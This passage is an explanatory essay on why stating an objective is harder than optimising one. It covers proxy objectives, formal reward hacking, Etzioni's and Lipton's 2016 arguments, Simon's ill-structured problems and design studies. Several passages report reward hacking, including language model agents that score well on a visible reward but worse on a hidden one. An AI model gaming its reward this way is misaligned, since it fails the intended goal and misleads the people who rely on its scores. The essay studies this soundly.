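# Why specifying what to optimise is harder than optimising a given objective

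## The argument and the terms it uses

Optimisation is the search for the best of many possible solutions to a problem. Nearly all of machine learning is optimisation, and so is much of the planning that companies and armies do by computer. Before the search can start, somebody has to write a rule for telling better solutions from worse ones, which is a different job from searching. In 2016 two computer scientists, Oren Etzioni and Zachary Lipton, argued that computers had become very good at searching, but that for many problems nobody knew how to write the rule. A few years later Etzioni also described common sense as largely unsolved. Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people use without stating it, such as knowing that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it there.

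### A delivery route and its score

A van driver leaves a depot with parcels for 148 addresses and must decide what order to visit them in. The textbook approach is to add up the distances between consecutive stops and prefer the order with the smallest total. That sum is an **objective function**, a rule that gives every candidate solution a number so that a computer can rank them. An **optimiser** is any procedure that searches for candidates that score well on a given objective function. A very simple one for the van would start from a random order, swap two stops, keep the swap if the total falls, and repeat until no swap lowers the total.

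The **intended goal** is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The delivery firm wants parcels to reach customers when they are in, and it wants the driver to get home safely and be willing to come back the next day. Total distance leaves most of this out, but the firm uses it because it is easy to compute. An objective function that stands in for the intended goal is a **proxy objective**. **Specification** is the act, or the result, of stating what counts as success in a form a machine can apply.

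Amazon's delivery routes show the gap between proxy and goal. Drivers often depart from the computed route they receive because they know where they can park, which roads are bad at which hour and which stops go well together, and the routing models lack this information. Cook, Held and Helsgaun report this in *Just Passing Through*, their account of a routing contest that Amazon held in 2021, in which the average route had 148 stops.

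A **verifier** is a program or model that decides whether a proposed solution passes. For the van, it might check that every address appears exactly once and that each parcel with a promised hour arrives within that hour. A verifier can also serve as a crude objective function if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists verifiers, human annotations and AI-generated labels as what developers use to build the proxies they train language models on.

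**Reward hacking** means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the intended goal. "Reward" is the name for the objective in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and feedback. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, as when the van's shortest route reaches every office after it has closed. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the designers have left a gap in the surrounding rules. If nobody programmed the rule that the route must include every stop, an optimiser can shorten it by leaving out the farthest village.

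A formal version exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, a policy being a complete rule for how to act. Write J_proxy(π) for the total that policy π earns on the proxy and J_true(π) for what it earns on the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

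In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of rewards is safe, because no plan that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). Small differences in value matter too. Rewarding all three rooms equally, at 1 each, is harmless if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more. As a rule of thumb, people can leave things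 out of a specification as long as the omissions, taken together, matter no more than any single thing they kept in.

People usually choose a hackable proxy because it works well on the solutions they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. That correlation can break down once the proxy is optimised. For example, shorter routes are probably better among those a human dispatcher would draw up, but an optimiser can also choose routes that a dispatcher would not.

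Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is the same kind of optimisation over a far larger set of candidates. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the patterns a network uses to recognise a face or a phrase emerge from training, which adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong; programmers do not write them in. A loss function L measures how wrong the output is. For each weight w, the training program works out how L would change if w moved slightly, then takes a small step of size η in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss is typically −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. In a later stage, developers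 often switch to a reward, which might come from human raters' preferences or from a check on a mathematical answer, and the steps then go towards a higher reward. People choose both the loss and the reward, and training adjusts the weights only in response to these.

### What Etzioni and Lipton wrote

In the spring of 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was asked on Quora what shortcomings he saw in deep learning. HuffPost republished his short reply as *The Pitfalls of Deep Learning*. He called AlphaGo a phenomenal technical achievement, then listed what it had depended on: a mass of labelled data of a kind available in games but not in most of life, networks that engineers had designed by hand for this one application, and people to specify the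 form of its inputs and the categories of its outputs.

In summing up, Etzioni wrote that once people have defined an objective function and turned a real task into an optimisation problem, computer science can solve it "given enough data and a successful representation (sooner or later)". But he added that many problems are ill-structured and need more analysis before anyone can formalise them. An ill-structured problem, in Herbert Simon's sense from the 1970s, lacks a definite test for solutions or a defined space of possible moves when work on it begins. Etzioni's example was the question "how do we formally write down the meaning of a single sentence?"

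He made the case at greater length in Wired the same year, arguing against fear as much as hype, under a headline that called deep learning "just math" rather than a dangerous magic genie. In the passage quoted in UW CSE's *Oren Etzioni in Wired*, he describes machine learning as one step in a research effort that might take decades or centuries, and dismisses the idea that it is about to run amok. At a conference in May he had said that "Machine learning is still 99% human work," using the number as a figure of speech rather than a measurement. According to Vanian (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*, he pointed out that people had built AlphaGo's networks and decided what data to feed them.

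Lipton was then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. His essay *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch*, which the data-science site KDnuggets published in July 2016, is the more careful statement about objectives. He observes that machine learning presupposes "a single scalar quantity whose maximization equates to success". This quantity is the share of images labelled correctly in image classification, closeness to reference translations in translation, and winning in chess or Go. He writes that outside such tasks, often "no one can say at present what the objective function should be".

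Lipton's main example is a machine doctor trained by reward, based on the results of treatment. The reward would have to measure quality of life and weigh keeping a limb against living longer. It would also have to weigh the clinic's revenue against the patient's health, and Lipton notes that placing an infinite value on life would oblige the doctor to see everyone for free. The right weights may also differ from one patient to the next. Human doctors routinely make these trade-offs without writing them down. A conversation partner is even harder to score. Lipton considers rewarding engagement but rejects the idea because trolling may maximise it. Kindness, informativeness and lasting friendship are other candidates, but he has no way to quantify them or to set the penalty for being obnoxious.

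Lipton suggests that machine learning may have advanced so fast because its researchers had undisputed scores, such as accuracy on a test set or a chess rating, and so avoided the quarrels that slow down more subjective disciplines. If so, progress would be slowest where people disagree about what to measure. Asked for the most unresolved problem in machine learning, Kevin Murphy, a researcher at Google, named learning from data without labels, and in particular the choice of objective function for it, in *The Most Unresolved Problem In Machine Learning*. The standard objective, making the observed data as probable as possible, seemed to him the wrong one.

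Lipton's 2016 claim that no dialogue program matched the conversation of an average ten-year-old is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fluent conversation in many languages among the things AI systems do with high proficiency, and records that leading systems pass medical licensing exams. Those exams have an answer key, so passing them does not resolve the question about the doctor's objective. The progress in conversation is more awkward for the essay, because machines became good conversation partners without anyone first settling what a conversation is for.

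### The argument in four premises

Neither man set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs:

1. Given an explicit objective, enough data and a workable representation, existing methods will optimise that objective sooner or later.
2. Many real problems are ill-structured, so that nobody can state such an objective for them without further analysis.
3. Deep learning cannot supply its own objective; people have to.
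4. Common sense is a problem of this kind.

Conclusion: deep learning alone will not yield common sense.

The first two premises stay close to Etzioni's words. Both he and Lipton hedge the claim about ill-structured problems. Etzioni says that these problems need more analysis, and Lipton says that nobody can state the objective "at present", but neither says that no objective exists. Lipton states the third premise more clearly, writing that the whole paradigm needs objectives fixed in advance. Etzioni's nearest remark is that AlphaGo could not specify its own input representation or output categories, which is a slightly different complaint.

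The term "common sense" appears in neither the Quora answer nor Lipton's essay, but it is prominent in a later source, Martin Ford's interview with Etzioni, *The AI Paradox* (2019). By then, Etzioni's institute had a project on the subject. In the interview, he says that a program may play superb Go and not notice that the room is on fire, and that machines struggle with questions most people answer at once, such as whether an elephant fits through a doorway. In his view, deep learning left common sense, reasoning and background knowledge largely unsolved. The link to missing objectives is explicit in a Bend Bulletin article that quotes him, *Is there a smarter path to artificial intelligence?* According to the article, deep learning succeeds where data are plentiful and "the tasks are well defined", and fails on open-ended problems of meaning, reasoning and common sense.

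Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a network trained on some other objective, one that people can state, might still pick up common sense along the way. To rule this out, the argument must also assume that a system becomes good at something only when an optimiser works on an objective for that very thing. Ford asked Etzioni whether common sense might emerge from enough data and better learning. Etzioni replied that deep networks were statistical models, a long way from anything in which one could see common sense emerging, and that he knew of no data to support the hope but would be excited to see some. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it is the part of the argument most vulnerable to later evidence, which could overturn it without refuting any of the four premises.

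The conclusion does not follow from the premise that stated objectives get optimised, but the premise explains why Etzioni and Lipton looked for the trouble in the objective rather than in slow computers or scarce data. Amazon's routing contest gives the premise a little support. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, note that most research on routing minimises something explicit, such as total time. The organisers instead wanted routes that experienced drivers would consider good, taking convenience and safety into account. Nobody could write that down as an objective, so they scored each proposed route by how far it differed from the one an experienced driver had actually taken, with zero for a perfect match. They invited methods that would learn from data and outperform traditional optimisation, but the winners, Cook and colleagues,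 were traditional optimisers, whose program scored 0.0248 against 0.0353 for the runner-up. Traditional methods did well once there was a score to optimise, but the organisers had to devise that score, and it was again a proxy.

Etzioni's question about the meaning of a sentence involves two obstacles, which Pedro Domingos, his colleague at the University of Washington, had distinguished a few years earlier. Domingos writes in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that a learning program combines a representation, an evaluation and an optimisation. The representation is the formal language in which the program expresses candidates, and the program cannot learn a candidate that this language cannot express. The evaluation is the objective function. How to "formally write down" a meaning is, on its face, a question about representation, since it concerns which notation could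 express the meaning. Deciding which of two proposed meanings is better is a question about evaluation, and it requires a notation first.

The obstacles can occur separately. A treatment plan is easy to write down as a list of drugs, doses and dates, and Lipton's difficulty is entirely about scoring it. In translation, there is no agreed notation for what a sentence means, yet Lipton could name the score that translation programs optimise, because two strings of words can be compared without writing down what either means. So a missing representation need not block progress if the score doesn't depend on it. This weakens Etzioni's example as support for the claim about objectives, and the doctor example supports it better.

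### Three senses of "harder"

To say that specifying an objective is harder than optimising it can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

One is that it takes more human effort. Etzioni's 99% was about this effort, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models it simply for people working with AI agents. A task consists of E separate decisions. The human effort H is the total spent on specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. For a fraction ν of the decisions, the novel ones, the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person must specify it, which takes about νE units of effort. A better agent lowers ν, but as long as ν stays above zero, doubling the number of decisions roughly doubles the specification effort. In one of Liang's simulations, the agent guesses correctly 99% of the time, and human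 effort falls from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06, of which 0.05 is spent on checking.

These figures illustrate the model but do not test it. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is built into the assumptions and that it would break if, for example, an agent learned the person's wishes during the task. The useful part of the model is that it separates checking from specifying. Automatic tests can reduce the work of checking to almost nothing, but the person still has to make the novel decisions, since a test that rejects a wrong answer does not supply the right one. Liang also assumes that people know what they want at the outset, but in exploratory work they often find out by looking at results, which keeps them involved for longer.

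"Harder" can also mean needing more computation, and in that sense the claim is often false. "Visit every stop once and keep the total distance low" is a one-line specification, but the number of possible orders for 148 stops has 259 digits. George Dantzig, who invented linear programming (minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints), used the smaller example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which can be done in 70! ways, or more than 10^100. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981), he calculates that an Earth covered in fast computers, running since the Big Bang, could not have checked them all. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, he adds that his algorithm, the simplex method, solves the problem in a split second on a modern machine.

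Dantzig's history also shows that computation and specification affect each other. When he began working on the Air Force's planning problem in 1946, it had no objective function. Officers would say that the goal was to win the war, but he could find no direct relation between that goal and the actions meant to serve it. Planners instead relied on ground rules issued by people in authority. Dantzig attributes the absence of explicit goals to the planners' lack of any means of computing with them. He wrote an objective into the model in mid-1947 and had a method for optimising it that summer. So at least some objectives are missing because nobody has yet had a reason to write them.

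Specifying is harder in one last sense, which is that a person who gets the specification wrong may receive no signal of it. A poor optimiser can be detected by comparing results, for example when its route is 90 kilometres long and somebody else's is 80. With a poor objective, the score can keep improving. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward at first rise together, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. The experimenters could see the collapse because they had a true reward to measure against, which is usually not available outside the laboratory.

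Current language models also have this problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of classic safety tests into text, gave the agents a visible reward and kept a second score hidden. Models of several sizes did well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden score, without any training that might have taught them to. Training them on the visible reward then widened the gap. The textbook remedy, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward. This is sound practice where such measures exist, but it is not much help to Lipton's doctor, because nobody can state the real measure of the doctor's task.

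People who know the work can sometimes supply the missing signal, as Amazon's drivers do when they leave the computed route. But their choices don't always reflect the intended goal. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers who departed from the recommended order tended to head for the nearest next stop, and that their routes were longer in both distance and time than the predicted optimum. Inexperienced couriers lost the most, which looks more like error than hidden knowledge. Some of the longer routes may still have been better, with easier parking or fewer stairs, which travel times would not show.

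## What makes a problem ill-structured

Etzioni wrote that many problems are ill-structured, a term AI researchers had been arguing about since the 1960s. They meant more by it than a missing objective, and some of the problems they called ill-structured have a clear objective. Showing that many real problems are ill-structured in their sense therefore does not show that many lack a statable objective.

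### A test for solutions

The earliest definition of a well-defined problem, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), requires only that a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), likewise asks for a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains* (2006), trace the idea to John McCarthy and note that "ill-defined" then covers any problem that lacks such a test.

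Minsky points out that all well-defined problems are trivial in one sense, since a program can test every candidate in turn, but this is hopeless in practice. He estimates that a full search would involve about 10^40 move choices in checkers and 10^120 in chess, and calculates that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess.

Minsky also considers a program that can only compare two attempts and pick the better one. If its judgements are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a computer can use them to make progress and return the best attempt it has found when time runs out. But the program has no goal, so it can't tell when it has finished. An objective function makes the same kind of comparison by giving each attempt a score. By Minsky's standard, a problem with an objective therefore still isn't well defined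 until someone specifies what score is good enough.

Around 1960 Walter Reitman, a psychologist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, studied a problem that had almost no test for a solution. He and Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. According to *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), Reitman searched the 150-page transcript for ideas for Argus, a computer model meant to complement the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program his colleagues Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had recently built. The composer's only firm instruction was that the result should be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning one that is incompletely specified, and observed that the composer generated all the other constraints along the way. In 1964 he proposed classifying problems by how much information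 their statement gives about the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves. On this view a problem can be ill-defined in several of these respects, and to different degrees.

### Simon's six criteria

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) wrote that he thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible. He instead listed six features and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them. Several of the features refer to a problem space, which is the set of situations a solver can represent and the moves between them.

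1. There is a definite test for proposed solutions, and a machine can apply it. The puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5, has such a test, because anyone can confirm by adding that 526485 + 197485 = 723970. A request to design a house does not.
2. A problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state that the solver reaches or considers on the way. In the puzzle where missionaries and cannibals must cross a river, the number of each on either bank and the position of the boat describe any situation. For a house, the space would have to cover geodesic domes, camel hides and ice.
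3. The space can also represent the moves, including illegal ones that the solver merely considers. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one, so it is easy to list every move of either kind. Someone who looks for a proof by working backwards from an unproved formula is considering moves that the rules of logic do not list.
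4. The space can represent anything that the solver may learn about the problem. A program that searches the river puzzle state by state learns only which states lead where. A mathematician may learn that the theorem resembles another one, and a space made up of formulas has no place for that.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the space predicts the effects of actions with complete accuracy. Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s met this condition by moving blocks in a simulated world of which it had an exact description. Frank Lloyd Wright's plans did not meet it, since his roofs often leaked and he presumably had not designed them to.
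6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation. Checking a move in the Tower of Hanoi takes an instant. The "best move" in chess has an exact meaning, but to apply it a computer would have to follow the game to every possible end.

Only the test for solutions concerns the objective. Of the other features, three concern representation, one prediction and one computation. A problem can be ill-structured only because it lacks a test. If a curator wants the most beautiful exhibition of eight photographs from a collection of a hundred, a computer can represent all 186 billion selections and move between them by swapping pictures, but it has no criterion for ranking them. A problem can also have a flawless test and still be ill-structured in Simon's sense, as his treatment of logic shows, so some ill-structured problems have objectives that people can state.

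### Hard, uncertain and multi-objective problems

Three other kinds of difficulty are easy to confuse with a lack of structure. The first is size, which is the only thing that makes the delivery route through 148 stops hard. Minsky would call that problem well defined once somebody set a distance to beat.

A problem can involve chance and still be well-structured. A backgammon player doesn't know what the dice will show, but knows the odds, and can choose the action a that maximises Σ p(s|a)·u(s), where p(s|a) is the probability that a leads to outcome s and u(s) is the value of that outcome. The problem would become ill-structured if the player could not list the outcomes or did not know what they were worth.

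In a multi-objective problem, people know what they care about but not how much each thing should count. Suppose delivery route A is 80 km long and makes 6 parcels late, B is 90 km with 1 late, and C is 95 km with 4 late. A computer can discard C without any weights, because B is better on both counts. To choose between A and B, it needs to know how many extra kilometres are as bad as one late parcel. If that number is λ, A's total is 80 + 6λ and B's is 90 + λ, so B is better when λ is above 2. Setting λ completes the specification. The architect's problem is harder because the list of things to care about is itself incomplete. Lipton's machine doctor has both problems, because some of the trade-offs Lipton describes lack only weights, while the right measure of quality of life is missing altogether.

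These distinctions are clear in Minsky's definition and less so in later ones. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals* (Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, 2009) counts a problem as ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open to interpretation or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterise them. Including "intractable" means that some problems count as ill-defined only because they are hard. Simon's requirement that computation be practicable has the same effect, and also makes the boundary depend on the computer. The psychologist Stephen Reed, who reassessed Simon's paper in 2016, classes checkers as well structured because its moves and its end are clearly specified, even though the board allows about 500 billion billion positions. But no machine could reliably identify safe moves until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that could never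 lose, after hundreds of computers had worked on the proof for nearly two decades. By the standard Simon applied to the best move in chess, checkers became more structured that year even though its rules hadn't changed.

### Proofs and chess

Simon argued that even proving a theorem in formal logic is not well structured for every solver, although a mechanical checker can test any proposed proof and there is no outside world to predict. People who prove difficult theorems bring in resources from outside the original problem space. They may reason about the logical system in a second language, use a table of truth values as a model, or borrow the plan of another proof. Under some definitions, a problem is well structured only if all such resources are fixed in advance. It then stops being well structured when a new one "occurs" to the solver partway through, even though the test for success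 stays the same. Simon thought that ingenuity generally consists of bringing in new resources this way. The theorem-proving programs of 1973 mostly failed on hard theorems, and he did not think that working faster within the original space would fix this.

He argues that choosing a single chess move is a well-structured problem for a program. The program replaces "best move" with a computable evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is, and looks for the move that scores highest, although that may not be the move that wins. A whole game is less well structured, because the player cannot take a move back and the opponent may reply in a way the evaluation did not predict. The player then has to work out a new problem from a new position.

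Simon argues that choosing a single move in chess is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is an ill-structured one. He imagines a simple chess program with a large store of recognition rules, each of which proposes a move when it detects a certain pattern on the board. An evaluator works out what might follow from each proposed move, and an updating routine records the opponent's reply and returns control to the rules. Only a few rules apply at any moment, and the patterns and moves they bring up are the whole problem the program is working on. After the opponent's next reply, a different few rules apply, so the problem changes during the game.

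Calling chess ill-structured stretches the term. The aim is to win throughout the game, and only the position and the program's estimate of it change. Lipton listed chess among the tasks with an undisputed score, which is the better classification for studying missing objectives. The later history of chess does support Simon, though, because this kind of ill-structuredness did not stop computers. In 1973 he referred to the best programs' modest ability, and by the end of the 1990s a program had beaten the world champion, although chess had become no better structured in his sense. But chess has a settled test for success, which the hard cases for Etzioni and Lipton lack.

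### How a house gets its specification

The house is a better test of Simon's position, because it starts with no definite criterion at all. He assumes an architect who is trying to be creative rather than taking a standard plan off the shelf. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect, Simon jokes, will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Following Reitman's analysis of the fugue, Simon describes how the rest of the specification appears:

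1. The task of designing a house brings to the architect's mind a list of things to settle early, such as the lot, the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. It also brings to mind a routine for doing the work.
2. The architect splits the task up. The house becomes a floor plan and a structure. The structure becomes support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities become plumbing, heating and electricity.
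3. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers or looks up what a heating system has to do, which is to keep the rooms at 70°F when it may be −5°F outside.
4. Memory and reference books also supply the options, in this case various fuels and ways of distributing heat.
5. The heating problem now has a test and a set of candidates, and an ordinary problem solver can work on it.
6. The architect adds the result to the drawings, notices something there that calls up a further requirement, and moves on to the next piece.

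The heating shows how a vague goal can turn into arithmetic. Suppose each square foot of wall loses k BTU of heat an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside, and the difference on the coldest night is 75 degrees. A house with A square feet of wall then needs 75kA BTU an hour that night. If k is 0.1 and A is 2,000, that is 15,000 BTU an hour, and we can check whether a given furnace supplies it. The client never mentioned this figure and may not know it exists.

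Simon's proposed machine has two parts. One is a problem solver like GPS, which works on one small, well-structured problem at a time. The other is a recognition system, which monitors the current problem and the drawings. When it recognises something familiar, it fetches new constraints, goals and options from long-term memory, and it can interrupt the solver. The two alternate because the solver can handle only a few items at a time, so most of what the architect knows is irrelevant at any given minute. Simon argues that gathering everything relevant at the outset would only move the knowledge from one part of memory to another, and the machine would still have to find each item when it was needed. A robot gets new information from the outside world, as the architect does from memory. When it meets something that its internal map left out, it revises the map and has a new well-structured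 problem.

Simon admits that solving the pieces separately makes it easy to neglect the connections between them. Aleven and colleagues give the example of designing a house for a swallow, where choosing a site limits the size of the house and choosing a size limits the possible sites. In a house for people, an architect might put the bedroom on the quiet side and find weeks later that the only place for the boiler is next to it. The finished design may meet every requirement the architect thinks of at the final check but break one that they set and met earlier. Other requirements may never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

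An architect's training reduces the damage by teaching ways to divide the work so that the parts affect each other as little as possible, and to settle matters such as style early so that they constrain everything that follows. Organisations have another safeguard, which Simon illustrates with Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The naval constructors drew up an approximate hull, then consulted the engineers about the machinery, the ordnance department about the guns and magazines, and so on through about fourteen departments. By the end the requirements overlapped, and the people involved held conferences to agree on the compromises that would least impair the ship. The long-term memory here was a set of people, so a requirement was less likely to be forgotten, because the department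 responsible for it was still involved.

A machine that worked as Simon describes would usually optimise an incomplete list of criteria, and formal results on incomplete objectives suggest that optimising hard makes the omissions harmful. Simon's architect partly avoids this harm by not optimising very hard.

### Simon's case against a boundary

Simon concludes from these examples that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of problem, and that AI needs no new kind of process for ill-structured ones. He writes that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that well-structured problems don't exist, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". In his view, programs had been dealing with ill-structured problems for years without anyone noticing. An early chess program that he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw had separate move generators for king safety,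 control of the centre and other goals, and it used each one only when the position called for it. Simon and John Hayes had also just built a program that read simple puzzle instructions in English and turned them into input for a solver like GPS.

This is the main objection to the premise about missing objectives. Simon would agree that nobody can state the architect's objective on the first day. But on his account, the "further analysis" that Etzioni asks for is more of the same problem solving, and a machine with enough knowledge could do it.

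Critics of AI had already replied that the real work lies in structuring a problem and that only routine is left afterwards. Newell and Simon answered that if this were so, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult, since the same formulation would serve for the rest. This counters the extreme version of the complaint, but it does not show how the effort divides between structuring and solving. Simon himself grants that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them. His view on whether specifying takes more work than optimising is therefore closer to Etzioni's than his thesis suggests.

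Simon also gives little evidence for his conclusion. The architect and the larger chess program are imaginary, and the battleship example is somebody else's description of a human organisation. He sets aside natural language understanding and perception of the world, although an architect needs both to find out what a client wants. He says that existing programs lacked a very large memory from which they could retrieve knowledge when they needed it. Large language models are arguably the nearest thing yet to such a memory, though they do not follow his diagram. His mechanism also only retrieves existing criteria. It works for heating because engineers agreed long ago on what a heating system should do, but it does not explain how anyone arrives at a criterion that nobody already remembers. Simon discussed a version of that puzzle elsewhere, in connection with Plato's *Meno*.

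Reed had worked with Simon on the river puzzle in the 1970s, and in 2016 he reviewed four decades of research to see whether ideas from such puzzles had carried over to ill-structured problems. He found that they largely had, although they sometimes worked differently. For example, designers break their work into subgoals, but unlike puzzle solvers, they keep returning to earlier parts and building on them. Borrowing from a similar problem also helps, but it can limit originality. In one study Reed describes, people who saw examples before designing a new toy produced toys that resembled the examples, even when they were told to avoid this.

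He also describes a study of three experienced programmers who had to design software for indexing a book. One of them recalled most of the design from memory and needed little planning. Another knew less about the task and had to backtrack to correct mistakes. This fits Newell's idea, mentioned by Aleven and colleagues, that the same problem may be ill-defined for one solver and well-defined for another. A lack of structure would then be partly a lack of knowledge, and giving a machine more knowledge could make some problems better defined for it.

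### When people disagree about success

In the same year as Simon's paper, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued for an opposing view in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They described where to put a freeway, how to set a tax rate and what to teach in schools as "wicked" problems, and held that such problems differ inherently from those that scientists and engineers usually solve.

One reason a problem can be ill-structured is that a planner cannot state it first and look for solutions afterwards. Reed repeats the example of street crime, which different people regard as a symptom of moral decay, permissiveness or a lack of opportunity. A planner who describes it as a lack of opportunity has nearly settled on a jobs programme, and one who describes it as permissiveness has nearly settled on stricter policing. To write an objective function for crime, somebody has to choose between these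 descriptions or combine them, and that determines much of what an optimiser will recommend.

The other reason is that the people affected disagree about what would count as success. Rittel and Webber write that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, and that a policy therefore cannot be meaningfully correct or false. A freeway that shortens suburban commutes may cut somebody else's neighbourhood in two. Simon's mechanism helps little here, because even if a planner with a perfect memory could recall every resident's criteria, the residents would still disagree. The Admiralty also had conflicting requirements, but its Board had the authority to settle them by approving a compromise.

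People can state an objective for a wicked problem. Someone planning a freeway could propose minimising construction costs plus the value of drivers' time, and a computer could then find the cheapest route. Rittel and Webber allow for this when they write that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". But they show that no analysis will produce an objective that everybody has to accept. For wicked problems, then, the premise that the objective is missing still holds despite Simon's objection, though in a changed form. These problems lack agreement on an objective, or somebody with the right to choose one, and a machine couldn't look up either. The argument doesn't apply to every ill-structured problem, because a couple who want a house may be unable to specify it and still agree completely once they see the right design. Reed leaves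 open whether wicked problems are harder than the design problems he considers, and suggests that they need a variety of theoretical approaches.

### Constraints that people can negotiate

The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel argued that even ordinary design differs substantially from puzzle solving. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992), he observed that the rules of a game define the game, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Most of an architect's constraints are negotiable. An architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing the job. The laws of nature can't be negotiated, but they leave most of the design open, since many different houses have beams that hold.

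To test whether this affected how people think, Goel gave professional designers a one-page brief and asked them to talk aloud for two to three hours while the experimenter played the client. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course package. Goel compared their transcripts with two that Newell and Simon had published of students working on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle transcripts and 1.3% in the design transcripts. The designers decided for themselves how to evaluate their work and when to stop, drawing on personal preference, professional practice and what the client seemed to expect. They also sometimes tried to change the client's requirements to suit a solution they already knew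 how to build.

The parts of the design problem were more loosely connected than those of the puzzle. The architect divided the post office into 34 components and made about 7% of the 1,122 possible connections between them. One of the students divided the puzzle into its six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. This looseness may be why an architect can work on a design piece by piece, as Simon said. But Goel explains it by the designer's freedom to choose which connections to attend to. A connection that the architect ignores may still exist in the building, like the one between the boiler and the bedroom.

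Goel's companion paper, *"Ill-Structured Representations" for Ill-Structured Problems*, adds that designers need vague sketches early in their work. Such sketches are hard to represent in a problem space, where each state is one definite situation, because a rough sketch can stand for many houses that the architect has not yet chosen between.

The study is small, and it compares experts on large, open tasks with undergraduates on an arithmetic puzzle, which would be expected to involve a lot of deduction. Goel also concedes that the two kinds of problem are difficult to tell apart at the level of individual states and the operations that change them, and that the differences emerge only in a more abstract description. Simon claimed there was no difference at the level of individual states and operations, so he and Goel could both be right if the same elementary steps are organised in very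 different ways. Simon's account has remained influential in the study of design. *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (Dorst, 2006) criticises it but acknowledges that it "still looms large" over the field.

Goel's most useful finding about objectives is that designers treat the goal as something they may change. An optimiser takes its objective as given, so a program that leaves the farthest village off the delivery route is reward hacking. A dispatcher who sends the van on the same route that morning may have improved the service if they first rang the village and agreed to deliver there every other day.

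## How far optimising a stated objective gets, and what it misses

In 2016, Etzioni's premise that stated objectives get optimised "sooner or later" rested on evidence from games, labelled images and a few similar tasks. The evidence is now much better, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, where the tests for success are unusually exact. But AI systems still can't solve some exactly stated problems, and some of their solutions pass the stated test but aren't what anybody wanted.

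### The verifier's law

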